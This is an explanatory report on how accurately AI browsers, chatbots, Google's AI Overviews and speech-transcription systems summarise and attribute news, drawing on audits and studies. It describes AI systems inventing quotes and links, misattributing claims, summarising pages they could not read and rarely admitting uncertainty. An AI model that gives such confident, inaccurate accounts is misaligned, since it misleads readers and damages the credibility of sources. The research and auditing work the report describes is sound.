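On typical news summaries, a strong model's judgements agree closely with people's. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.5 with human annotators on 880 sentences and found 94% agreement. Two people who marked 269 of these sentences independently agreed on 87%. The researchers compared the model with labels on which the annotators had already settled their differences, so its higher figure doesn't prove that it is more reliable than a person. The annotators found no fault with about 81% of the sentences, so a judge that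 approved everything would also have scored about 81%. In customer support, *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025) reports that an AI judge matched an expert auditor better than ordinary annotators did on almost every measure, across 522 cases.

Agreement is much lower on difficult cases. Bao and colleagues chose summaries on which popular automatic checkers disagreed, and the best of 12 checkers reached 58% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The human experts also missed errors and often disagreed until they had discussed the cases.

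Checkers have improved since then but are still far from perfect. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), the best one scored 76 out of 100 on a standard set of news summaries, and the next best scored 70. Some of the apparent mistakes may come from flaws in the test, because *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) found ambiguous and wrong labels in such benchmarks. *Verify with Caution* (2025) found that automatic checkers can misjudge the accuracy of some systems more than others, so comparisons between products need particular care.

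### The audit of Chrome, Edge and Comet

The browser audit by Xia and colleagues is the largest test of this kind on products people use. They chose 15 American outlets, five each from the left, centre and right, including The New York Times, Reuters and Fox News. From each outlet they took 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened the articles in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser Comet and asked each browser's assistant for its default summary. All three produced usable summaries of 13,777 articles, which gave 41,331 summaries. GPT-5.5 then marked every sentence.

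| Browser | Supported sentences | Contradicted | Unverifiable | Summaries with every sentence supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge | 88.3% | 1.8% | 9.9% | 25.3% |
| Comet | 83.4% | 2.4% | 14.3% | 42.1% |
| Chrome | 76.6% | 3.3% | 20.1% | 12.1% |
| Average | 82.8% | 2.5% | 14.7% | 26.5% |

Accuracy depended less on the news source than on the browser. Average accuracy ranged from 79.0% for Fox News articles to 87.0% for articles from the libertarian magazine Reason, but left, centre and right outlets did not differ significantly as groups. By topic, accuracy ranged from 80.7% for guns to 85.7% for courts.

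Xia and colleagues contrast their results with less favourable audits of chatbots, such as the EBU and BBC study. According to the Pew Research Center, 45% of answers in that study had at least one significant issue. The two results are compatible because those chatbots had to find sources and answer questions about the news, while the browsers only had to summarise an open page.

The browsers' models will have changed since March, though not necessarily for the better. *GauntletScore* cites a leaderboard run by the company Vectara. In October 2026, the leaderboard showed hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2% for the latest models of four leading companies, including OpenAI and Google. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. The leaderboard uses different texts and a different checker, so its rates can't be compared with the audit's.

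### What the averages mean for one summary

The 90 summaries the researchers examined by hand had about ten sentences each. At the average rates, a ten-sentence summary contains about 8.3 supported sentences, 1.5 unverifiable ones and 0.25 contradicted ones, or one contradicted sentence for every four summaries.

If errors were independent, meaning that a mistake in one sentence made a mistake in another neither more nor less likely, the chances for a ten-sentence summary would be:

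*every sentence supported: 0.828¹⁰ ≈ 15%*

*at least one sentence contradicted: 1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%*

In the audit, 26.5% of summaries were fully supported, well above the predicted 15%. This suggests that errors cluster, so that some summaries have none and others have several. The same calculation predicts 29% for Edge (the actual figure was 25%), 16% for Comet (42%) and 7% for Chrome (12%), so most of the gap comes from Comet. Differences in length could explain part of the gap, since a five-sentence summary has fewer chances to go wrong than a fifteen-sentence one.

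Across the three browsers, nearly three in four summaries contained at least one sentence that the article didn't fully support. Edge had the lowest share of these sentences, but a Comet user was more likely to get a summary without any.

Xia and colleagues do not report how many summaries contained a contradiction. For ten-sentence summaries at the average rate, the share could be at most 25%, and only if no summary had more than one. The share would be lower if contradictions clustered in the same summaries, so 22% is probably close to the upper limit.

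### What the errors were

To find the causes, an annotator examined the 880 sentences in those 90 summaries and found that 19 were contradicted and 144 were unverifiable. The table combines the two groups.

| Cause | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong attribution | 51 | A summary credited local officials with details that only one campaigner had given |
| Overstatement or overinterpretation | 37 | A summary gave a reason for the removal of some books that the article only implied |
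| Inaccurate wording | 27 | "Few attempts" at reconciliation became none |
| True background | 19 | A summary described two stock indices as Indian, which they are, but the article hadn't mentioned it |
| Other text on the page | 19 | A summary took the name of a town from the title of an embedded video |
| Invention | 9 | A summary gave "security concerns" as Donald Trump's reason for not naming target cities |
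| Correction of the source | 1 | An article gave a chapter title as the title of Anthony Fauci's book, and the summary gave the right one |

Xia and colleagues conclude that most inaccuracies are minor and that inventions make up about 1% of all sentences. However, the nine inventions were in nine different summaries, so one summary in ten contained an invention. Some errors classed as wording also change the meaning. For example, saying that a politician made few attempts to reconcile with a rival is different from saying that the politician made none.

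In other cases the scoring is too strict. Of the 163 sentences scored as faulty, 39 add true background, use text from elsewhere on the page or give the corrected book title, and many of these would not mislead anyone. Counting all 39 as acceptable would raise the accuracy of this sample from about 81% to 86%.

The audit covered mainstream political news in English, with no trade titles or forums, and the researchers removed items that were only podcasts or video. Wrong attribution was the most common fault. It could do more damage in trade news, where it matters whether a manufacturer or an outside engineer blames the glue.

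Access may be a bigger problem for niche sources than it was in the audit, where the researchers used paid subscriptions to get past paywalls. When a page was blocked by a test to check that the visitor was human, Chrome sometimes produced a plausible summary anyway. The researchers discarded 628 Chrome summaries because a screenshot showed such a test, compared with seven each for Edge and Comet. The accuracy figures therefore apply only when the browser can read the article, and it may not be able to read a subscriber-only newsletter.

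### A calmer tone

Xia and colleagues also used language models and other software to rate the tone of the articles and their summaries. About 31% of articles with a political slant received a less slanted summary, and 95% of neutral articles received a neutral one. Summaries reduced anger in 56% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in only 2% of the others. Of the articles with a personal tone, 73% received a more impersonal summary. Fear changed less consistently, with summaries reducing it in 21% of fearful articles and introducing it in 12% of the others.

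Summaries softened 41% of articles favourable to Republicans but 23% of those critical of them. For Democrats, the figures were 35% and 33%. Among the browsers, Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles and 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet did so about equally often for both sides. Edge also toned down anger most often (73%) and Comet least often (42%).

After reading a small sample, Xia and colleagues suggest that the articles themselves explain part of the difference between the parties. Praise often lies in the choice of facts and quotations, which a summary easily loses, while criticism is often the main substance of an article. But they also found signs that Edge treats some articles differently. Edge usually introduces its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" in 6.6% of summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9%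 of summaries of pro-Democratic ones.

In a check of only 25 articles and their summaries, the software agreed with a human annotator on 80% of ratings for both slant and anger, and on 74% for fear. The general direction of the changes is therefore more certain than the exact percentages.

AI summaries may help readers by calming the news, or they may remove something the writer meant to convey. Partisan coverage can increase hostility between voters, and negative coverage drives some people away from news, so a calmer version may keep them informed. But a journalist's tone can show how urgent or important a matter is, and an open bias at least lets readers see where the writer stands. Xia and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities, but they did not test how the summaries affected readers.

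Which interpretation fits depends on whether the tone carried information. Readers lose little when a summary removes "shocking" from a report on a budget vote. But suppose the editor of the dental newsletter, who has repaired sterilisers for twenty years, writes "I would not run this machine until someone has checked the seal." If the summary says "some concerns remain", readers lose a professional judgment. Many newsletters and podcasts attract subscribers because of their author's voice, so the loss is probably greater for them than for the outlets in the audit, though the audit didn't measure this.

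Summaries can also make a story sound harsher. When all three browsers' summaries of an article added fear or negativity, it was usually because they condensed a criticism and dropped the context that softened it. One MSNBC article discussed a proposal to send Americans "DOGE dividend checks" for 20 paragraphs, with arguments from both sides. Summaries of it opened with blunt statements that the payments would almost certainly never come.

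### Summaries of summaries

The steriliser recall may pass through more than one model. An industry website might publish an AI summary of the newsletter, and a morning briefing might then summarise the website. If each step matched the audit's average, the newsletter would support 82.8% of the sentences in the website's summary and about 69% (0.828 × 0.828) of those in the briefing, assuming the second model neither dropped nor corrected any of the first one's errors. Comparing the briefing only with the website would still give 82.8%.

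*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng et al., 2025) measured how errors build up when models repeatedly rewrite a text, though it mainly studied translation rather than summaries. Models translated short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story originally described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a £50,000 car. After ten round trips through Thai, a bus had been fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion.

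Accuracy fell much more slowly when the texts went through French, which is closer to English, than when they went through Thai. With a Llama model, the accuracy of news stories fell by an average of 0.004 per round with French and 0.018 with Thai, on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeated rephrasing within English also reduced accuracy. Stricter instructions and a lower randomness setting limited the loss.

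The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters (numbers set during training), so current products may distort texts more slowly. But Mohamed and colleagues caution that the texts they used may lack the rare information typical of specialised fields, so it is unclear whether a trade report would be distorted more.

Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested something closer to repeated summarising in *Lost Before Translation*. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash an invented 195-word news story about library renovations and asked it to pass on "the important parts" to another AI agent, which received the same instruction. After 100 steps, an average of 8.8 of the story's 26 tracked details remained, with most of the loss in the first 20 steps. The city's name remained in every chain, but the council's vote count remained in only 30% of them. Percentages and quotations disappeared quickly, and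 hedged statements such as "likely to increase" had a half-life of one step.

The story also shrank to about 50 words, so much of this was ordinary shortening. *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (2019) helps to separate the effect of shortening from that of repeated summarising. It compared summaries written in a chain with a control group written outside it. The chained summaries kept fewer key facts at every step, and the loss was worst for a study's outcomes and conclusions.

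Repeated rewriting also changes how certain a text sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very hesitant to absolutely certain, and put each through 100 rewriting steps. All ten ended up moderately confident. As the claims pass from model to model, the repair engineer's tentative suspicion about the glue might therefore sound more certain, and the manufacturer's firm assurance about other seals might sound less certain.

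*Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports, however, that errors can persist, fade or grow as text passes between models, and that a later model sometimes recovers the correct information. The 69% for the briefing is therefore an illustration rather than a forecast.

A single product can also produce summaries of summaries. To handle a very long document, it may split the text into sections, summarise each one and merge the results, possibly several times. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warn that this can amplify hallucinations. In their tests on court records and books, the merged summaries were generally more faithful when the model also received relevant passages from the original at each merge. A morning briefing that has only the website's summary of the recall cannot use the original newsletter in this way.

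## Wrong quotes and wrong sources

An AI answer can get a fact right but credit it to the wrong person or page. This can do harm because readers use names and links to judge how far to trust a claim and where to check it.

### Kinds of attribution error

Many of the best-documented examples come from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC. In 2025 they had journalists grade chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports the results, and its *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) catalogues the errors. The last example in the table comes from a test by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, described in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

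| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented quote | Perplexity's answer about a refuse collectors' strike in Birmingham quoted a city council spokesperson, but the BBC could not find the words anywhere |
| Altered quote | In the same answer, a union leader spoke of "drastic pay reductions". Her actual words were "savage pay cuts" |
| Real quote, wrong person | ChatGPT had Volodymyr Zelensky call a minerals deal "balanced and fair". Ukraine's economy minister had said it |
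| A person's opinion given as the outlet's | Copilot credited a claim about climate change and forest fires to an analysis by the German broadcaster ZDF. It came from a researcher at Imperial College London |
| True claim, unhelpful link | ChatGPT linked the date of Pope Francis's election to a Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle |
| Invented link | ChatGPT cited articles by the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that, according to RTP's online team, do not exist |
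| Credit to a copy | Perplexity Pro cited republished versions of Texas Tribune articles in three out of ten tests |

Some of these errors could be especially damaging to a niche source. A newsletter that depends on its reputation for fairness may get the blame when a chatbot presents an interviewee's opinion as the newsletter's own. In a British survey that the EBU cites, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors.

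Citing copies of a report can also make a claim look better confirmed than it is. Suppose four websites rewrite the dental newsletter's report on the steriliser recall, and a chatbot cites all four. The reader sees four sources that agree, although only one editor did any reporting.

### How the errors arise

A language model can write a quotation like any other text, by predicting likely words, so the quotation may not match the source unless the software copies it from the page. Web addresses follow patterns, often including the outlet's name, a date and part of the headline, so a model can also produce a convincing address for an article that never existed.

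Some systems may write the answer first and then look for pages to attach to it. A page on the same subject can look like a good match without containing the claim. Journalists at Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research but do not support the text. Outsiders usually can't tell whether a product finds its sources before or after writing the answer. Oumi, an AI company that tested Google's search summaries, points out that Google may also supply its model with text from pages it never shows the user.

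Models also blend text from several pages. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as denouncing a "stupid trade war". He had said, "It's a very stupid thing to do." Several news outlets had reported that he called the trade war "stupid", and Radio-Canada's reviewer thought the model had probably turned their paraphrase into a quotation.

In other cases the model answers without opening any source. Hours after the US captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Wired asked ChatGPT about it, and ChatGPT answered that it had not happened. The Tow Center asked the same question on 5 January, two days after the capture, and got the right answer because ChatGPT searched the web. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) explains that searching takes time and computing power, so software decides for each question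 whether to search.

*Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* notes that a search can also lead to a wrong answer if the question contains a mistaken name, the retrieved page lacks the necessary facts, or the page is in a language the model handles poorly. When publishers restrict access, credit may also shift to copies of their articles. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, the program that collects web pages, but in the Tow Center's test ChatGPT cited a copy of a USA Today article on Yahoo News. A trade newsletter that blocks AI companies could likewise lose credit for its reporting while the reporting still appears in AI answers.

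Chatbots rarely decline to answer. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. The EBU cites OpenAI research suggesting that training and testing reward guessing over admitting uncertainty.

### Citation precision and recall

Two measures describe how well an answer's links support its text:

*citation precision = links that support their statement ÷ all links*

*citation recall = statements that their links fully support ÷ all statements that need a source*

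Suppose a chatbot answers a question about the steriliser recall with four statements:

1. A manufacturer is recalling door seals for one model of steriliser. (Links: the newsletter, the manufacturer's home page and a page about an older recall.)
2. The recall covers only lot 15. (Link: the newsletter.)
3. Three practices have reported escaping steam. (Link: the newsletter.)
4. The manufacturer considers machines with other seals safe to use. (No link.)

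The newsletter supports the first three statements, but the home page and the page about the older recall support none of them. Three of the five links support the statements they are cited for, so citation precision is 60%. Citation recall is 75% because three of the four statements have support.

A high score on one measure can hide a low score on the other. If the chatbot had linked to the newsletter only once, for the first statement, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 25%. An answer with many links for every statement may have high recall but low precision, so the reader has to open many pages to find the right one. Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT with an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but the answer referred to only three of them. The other six included reports on first-class train seats and a mumps outbreak in 2012.

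Neither measure shows whether a statement is true. The fourth statement about the recall is accurate, but the reader has no link to check it against.

### Tests of chatbots in 2025

The Tow Center tested eight AI search tools in February 2025 and published the results in March. Its researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and link, making 1,600 queries in total. An ordinary Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results, but the AI tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. The error rate was 37% for Perplexity and 94% for Grok 3.

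ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 excerpts and signalled doubt in only 15 answers. 154 of Grok 3's links led to error pages. Licensing deals between publishers and AI companies didn't guarantee correct credit. ChatGPT identified only one of ten excerpts from the San Francisco Chronicle, whose owner has a deal with OpenAI, and gave no link for that one.

Few people use AI search to identify excerpts, and the researchers ran each query only once. The tools have changed considerably since then, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current products perform.

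The EBU and BBC study tested chatbots in conditions closer to ordinary use. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries put the same 30 questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini (2.5 Flash), Copilot and Perplexity. The questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", came from real searches by the broadcasters' audiences. 271 journalists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They counted a problem as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

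The table shows what share of the 2,709 core answers had a significant issue. For quotes, the share is based only on the 1,053 answers that contained them.

| Chatbot | Any issue | Sourcing | Direct quotes | Missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 20% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 4% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 11% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 11% | 10% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 12% | 14% |

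Gemini raised the overall figures considerably. Across the other three chatbots, about 34% of answers had a significant issue of some kind, and 18% had a significant sourcing issue. The chatbots differed much less on accuracy, with significant problems in 18% to 22% of each one's answers.

Two problems account for most of Gemini's result. It gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it attributed information to an outlet, with phrases such as "according to", but linked to a different source or to none. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers.

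The test may have encouraged the second habit. The broadcasters began each question with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied only by mentioning the outlet's name. People who don't name an outlet might therefore see fewer false credits, but asking a chatbot what a favourite newsletter reported gives it much the same instruction.

The graders worked for the organisations whose journalism the chatbots were using, so they had an interest in the outcome. They were also well placed to recognise a misused report, and a second team checked every issue they had marked as significant. The rate of significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. The study wasn't designed to determine how much of this variation came from the language, the broadcaster's presence on the web or the strictness of its graders.

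The BBC had run a similar test in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37%. The real improvement may have been larger, because the first round used paid versions of three of the chatbots. But the second round probably included fewer questions about breaking news, which are harder for chatbots to answer.

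All the broadcasters are prominent in their own countries, and those that normally block AI crawlers lifted the blocks for the test. A small trade newsletter would probably be harder for a chatbot to find and use. Two findings in the study weakly support this. Answers in English were more likely to include links than answers in other languages, and the Georgian broadcaster GPB reported that chatbots mostly relied on English-language material even when it asked them for GPB content.

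### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

The EBU left out Google's AI Overviews because they often didn't appear for its questions. Two later studies examined them.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending US searches into Google over 40 days in March and April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions. The researchers used a language model to split 7,491 overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the pages its overview cited.

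| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A cited page explicitly supported the claim | 84.6% |
| The cited pages supported it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| No cited page mentioned it | 7.0% |
| A cited page contradicted it | 2.7% |
| The cited pages disagreed with one another | 1.4% |

The last three groups add up to 11.0%, or about one claim in nine. The true share is probably lower, because the software did not read cited pages on social media and video platforms, and some weather forecasts and school closure notices had changed by the time it downloaded the pages. If the unread pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share would fall to about 5.3%.

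The model that judged the claims seems to have been reliable. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 98 of 100 cases, and both mistakes favoured Google. The test was also lenient in one way, because a claim passed if any cited page supported it. The median overview cited eight pages, so a reader might have to open all of them to find the evidence.

Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the credibility of the websites an overview cited and the share of its claims that were supported (0.045, where 0 is none and 1 is perfect). A trade publication's good reputation therefore doesn't ensure that overviews will represent it accurately.

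Overviews do draw on obscure websites, since 56% of the sites they cited appeared only once in the 40 days. In the hobbies and leisure category, 91.4% of claims had support, slightly more than the average of 89.0%. But trending searches are popular by definition, and half of these were about sport, so few would resemble a dental nurse's question about door seals.

The second study used harder questions. At the request of The New York Times, Oumi tested Google's overviews on 4,326 factual questions in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. The Times article, which the Miami Herald reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports that the share of answers that were correct rose from 85% to 91%. Among the correct answers, the share that were ungrounded, meaning the linked pages didn't fully support them, rose from 37%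 to 56%.

The share that was both correct and grounded can be estimated from these figures:

*October: 0.85 × (1 − 0.37) ≈ 54%*

*February: 0.91 × (1 − 0.56) ≈ 40%*

Oumi's own figure for February is 39%. Google's answers had therefore become more accurate but harder to check.

An answer counted as correct if it got the requested fact right, even if other details were wrong. It counted as grounded only if the sources supported every claim in it, including unrequested background. An answer could also be wrong when it included a good link. According to one overview, there was no record of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but the overview linked to the hall's website, which lists him as a member. Another gave the wrong year for the Bob Marley Museum's opening, citing a Facebook post without the date, an imprecise travel blog and a Wikipedia article that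 gave two different years.

Oumi found that the sources supported only 67% of individual claims, compared with 89.0% in the study by Xu and colleagues. Part of the gap probably arises because Oumi compared claims only with the passages that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used the main text of each page. Their study would therefore count support further down the page that Oumi's would miss.

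### Google's objections

Google told the Times that the test had "serious holes". It objected that the questions came from SimpleQA, an OpenAI collection that includes wrong answers, and that they don't reflect what people search for. It also objected that Oumi had used one AI system to grade another, according to Ortiz (2026) in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*.

The point about real searches has some merit. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* notes that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so the error rate on it should be higher than for everyday searches. Maarten Sap, who studies language technology at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this objection was "somewhat valid", though he considered outside tests essential.

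The other objections are weaker. Webb (2026) gives Oumi's reply in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Google has its own version of SimpleQA with checked answers, and Oumi says Gemini models' scores on it are within about three percentage points of their scores on the original. Oumi's staff also checked some of the automatic verdicts by hand and found few errors, but one sample contained only 25 overviews.

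The objections also apply more to the size of the error rates than to the change between October and February, because Oumi used the same questions both times. Difficult questions may also be the more relevant test for niche subjects, since a question about the lot number of a steriliser seal is more like one about a museum's opening date than a search for last night's football score.

### Why the headline figures differ

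The 45% from the EBU and BBC study seems to clash with the browser audit, in which articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in their summaries. The results differ partly because the chatbots had to find their own sources, while the browsers summarised an open page.

The two studies also used different units. The EBU and BBC study counted whole answers, while the browser audit's main figure was based on sentences. The choice of unit can greatly change the error rate. Xu and colleagues found that 11.0% of the claims in the overviews they examined lacked support, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one such claim.

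The figures also depend on what counts as an error. The EBU's 45% covers only problems that could materially mislead a reader, and including minor problems raises it to 81%. The 45% also includes missing links and missing context, which the browser audit didn't score. The EBU's closest equivalent to the audit's measure is the 20% of answers with a significant accuracy problem, but that is still a share of whole answers.

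The browser audit is the better guide for someone who has the dental newsletter open and wants a shorter version. The studies of chatbots and overviews are more relevant to someone who asks a general question about steriliser recalls and lets the software choose the sources.

### Invented quotes in print

Writers who use AI tools can end up publishing invented quotes. In August 2024 the Associated Press reported that a journalist at the Cody Enterprise, a small newspaper in Wyoming, had resigned after admitting that he used AI in his stories. A reporter at a rival paper, the Powell Tribune, had become suspicious of quotes in them, including some from the state's governor.

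In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed AI-generated quotations to a volunteer programmer. The reporter said he had used AI tools while collecting quotations from the programmer's blog and had ended up with paraphrases. The programmer pointed out that he had never written the quoted words.

In both cases, someone close to the subject noticed the mistake. Readers of a specialist title may be equally alert, but an AI summary can spread the quote to people who are less likely to notice. The summary would be factually wrong even though it matched the article, and the invented quote would seem more credible because a real publication had printed it.

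AI answers can also use AI-generated text as a source. In one example from the EBU, Gemini cited a promotional website that publishes AI-generated news. In another, it supported a claim about Greenland with a link to a shared Gemini conversation.

### Proposed fixes

The EBU's toolkit describes 38 ways an answer can fail and what a good one would contain. A quotation should reproduce the speaker's exact words in the same order and name the right speaker. An answer should attribute opinions to the people who hold them and keep the chatbot's own judgements separate from those of its sources. Every key claim should have a relevant source that contains the information and is easy to open. The tone should reflect how certain the facts are.

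The accompanying report asks AI companies to publish their error rates regularly, by language and market. It calls for citations in an agreed format with prominent links to the original, and for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work.

Some of these standards would be easier to meet than others. To check a quotation from a written source, software only has to search the page for the same words, and it can remove the quotation marks if it doesn't find them. A similar test can catch dead links. Checking whether a page supports a paraphrase is harder, because a person or a second model has to interpret both texts. The EBU acknowledges that deciding whether a source is reliable enough to cite is a matter of judgement. This is particularly difficult with niche sources, since a forum thread may be a poor source on an election but the best one available on a rare steriliser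 fault.

The toolkit is a checklist and includes no test of whether following it reduces errors. The BBC's results improved before the toolkit was published, so the toolkit cannot have caused the improvement. The two studies of Google's overviews can't show an effect either, because they examined a product that the EBU had not tested. Measuring the toolkit's effect would require the same questions and grading standards before and after a company adopted the recommendations. Accuracy and sourcing would also need separate scores, since Oumi's results show that one can improve while the other gets worse.

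## Podcasts as source and as output

A printed article names the people it quotes, but in a podcast the voice is often the only clue to who is talking. Before a language model can summarise an episode, other software has to transcribe the speech and identify the speakers, and it can get either wrong. Language models also produce podcasts by turning a document or a day's news into a conversation between synthetic hosts, and they can add to or change the original content.

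### From a conversation to a summary

Speech recognition software converts the recording into text and timestamps each word. Speaker labelling software then cuts the recording into short stretches, represents the voice in each as a list of numbers, and gives stretches with similar numbers the same label. If the software has samples of known voices, it can attach names. Otherwise a person or a model has to work out who "Speaker 1" is, for instance from the introductions. A language model then summarises the labelled transcript.

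Suppose a podcast for dental technicians discusses the steriliser recall. The host, Anna, says, "It's only one lot, so everyone else can carry on as normal." Her guest Ben, a repair engineer, answers, "I wouldn't. I think it's the glue, and that could affect other lots."

If the software labels Ben's answer as Anna's, the summary may report that the host suspects the glue. Listeners might then dismiss the suspicion because it seems to come from the host rather than from someone who repairs the machines.

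The opposite mistake, labelling Anna's remark as Ben's, is worse. The transcript then has Ben saying that everyone else can carry on as normal, followed by "I wouldn't." A model that shortens this to one sentence may present the view Ben rejected as his own, writing, "A repair engineer says that practices with seals from other lots can carry on as normal."

In both cases the summary matches the transcript, so only someone who listened to the recording would discover the error.

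### Words that nobody said

Researchers usually measure speech recognition with a single figure:

*word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken*

If Ben says "the recall covers only lot fifteen" and the software writes "the recall covers lot fifty", one of the six words is missing and another is wrong, so the word error rate is 33%. In an hour-long episode of 9,000 words, the same two mistakes would raise the rate by only about 0.02 percentage points, although they would still mislead readers about which machines the recall covers.

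Speech recognition can also add whole sentences that nobody said. For their 2024 paper *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper, an OpenAI speech recognition model. In spring 2023 they gave it 13,140 short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained invented phrases or sentences. One person said, "pick the bread and peanut butter." Whisper changed this to "Take the bread and add butter", then added a recipe that called for a large mixing bowl.

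The recordings averaged ten seconds. At the measured rate of 1.4%, an hour of similar speech would contain about five invented passages. The true rate was probably higher, because Koenecke and colleagues found inventions by transcribing each recording twice and looking for text that changed. They would have missed any that stayed the same. Long pauses made inventions more likely.

These figures are now largely out of date. In December 2023, Whisper still invented text for only 12 of the 187 recordings where it had done so before. Services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable inventions from the same recordings. But the researchers had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, so the comparison doesn't show that the other services never invent text.

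Later tests used speech closer to that in podcasts. For *J-j-j-just Stutter* (2025), Sridhar and Wu hand-transcribed 2,621 three-second clips from podcasts with people who stutter. The table compares the output of two versions of Whisper with transcripts that left out the stuttering.

| Version | Speech | Word error rate | Clips with invented text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-v2 (2022) | Fluent | 23% | 3.3% |
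| Large-v2 (2022) | Stuttered | 49% | 14% |
| Large-v3 (2023) | Fluent | 23% | 0.9% |
| Large-v3 (2023) | Stuttered | 42% | 2.9% |

The newer version invented text much less often, and its inventions were usually shorter. It tended to add a word or two at the end of a sentence, while the older version sometimes added thanks to viewers or a request to subscribe. But some of the newer version's mistakes were still insulting or alarming. When one speaker repeated a sound in the word "earth", it wrote "oink" several times, and it transcribed "aircraft hummin" as "aircraft handguns".

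Three-second clips give the model little context, so the word error rates are probably higher than for a whole episode. Most podcast speakers do not stutter, so the rows for fluent speech are the better guide to an ordinary show. But a transcript of someone who stutters is more likely to contain words they never said, and a summary could then repeat those words as the speaker's opinion.

### How the type of speech matters

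Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, tested more than 20 speech models on up to 1,000 recordings each from several settings. These are the results for Whisper large-v3:

| Type of speech | Word error rate | Recordings with invented text |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks | 2.2% | 0.3% |
| Medical conversations | 19.2% | 4.5% |
| General conversation | 15.5% | 7.9% |
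| Meetings | 23.4% | 10.1% |
| US Supreme Court hearings | 18.8% | 15.4% |

Across the models, transcripts contained invented text more often when the type of speech was less like an audiobook. This is a reason to expect errors with specialist podcasts, which are full of interruptions and technical terms. But many podcasters record with good microphones in quiet rooms, so their audio may be easier to transcribe than a recording of a meeting.

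The rates of invented text in this table cannot be compared with the 1% from the earlier study. Atwany and colleagues used a language model to identify hallucinated transcripts, and some of those it flagged may have been bad mishearings. For example, it flagged "The song is Erasmus" when the speaker had said "probably I had asthma". In a check of 500 samples, most of them badly transcribed, the model's labels matched people's about 60% of the time, while people agreed with one another 71% of the time.

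A transcription model with a higher word error rate may still invent less text. On general conversation, HuBERT, an older model, had a word error rate of 21.3%, compared with 15.5% for Whisper, but it invented text in only 2.4% of recordings, compared with 7.9% for Whisper. HuBERT's errors may also be easier to spot, because it tends to produce garbled words where Whisper produces fluent sentences. Someone who needs to know what an engineer said about a seal may be safer with a garbled word, because it prompts them to listen again.

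There seem to be no comparable figures for speech recognition in the chatbots and podcast apps of late 2026. Whisper improved considerably between 2022 and 2023, so current systems probably do better than the ones in these tests, but it isn't clear by how much.

### Garbled names

Automatic transcription still had trouble with names at the end of 2025. Language Log's *Name-transcription slop* (2025) looks at YouTube's automatic transcript of the closing credits of *On the Media*, a radio show and podcast about journalism. The transcript got Molly Rosen and Katya Rogers right, but it turned the presenters Brooke Gladstone and Micah Loewinger into "Broo Gladstone" and "Michael Owinger". It also misspelled or shortened at least four other names and did not label speakers.

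The blog attributes the odd spellings to the way current systems build words from fragments of a few letters. Such a system can write a name that no one has ever had. Niche podcasts mention many people, companies and products that rarely appeared in the software's training data, so it may misspell those names most often. A summary may then credit a claim to a person who doesn't exist, and someone searching for the manufacturer's name won't find the episode.

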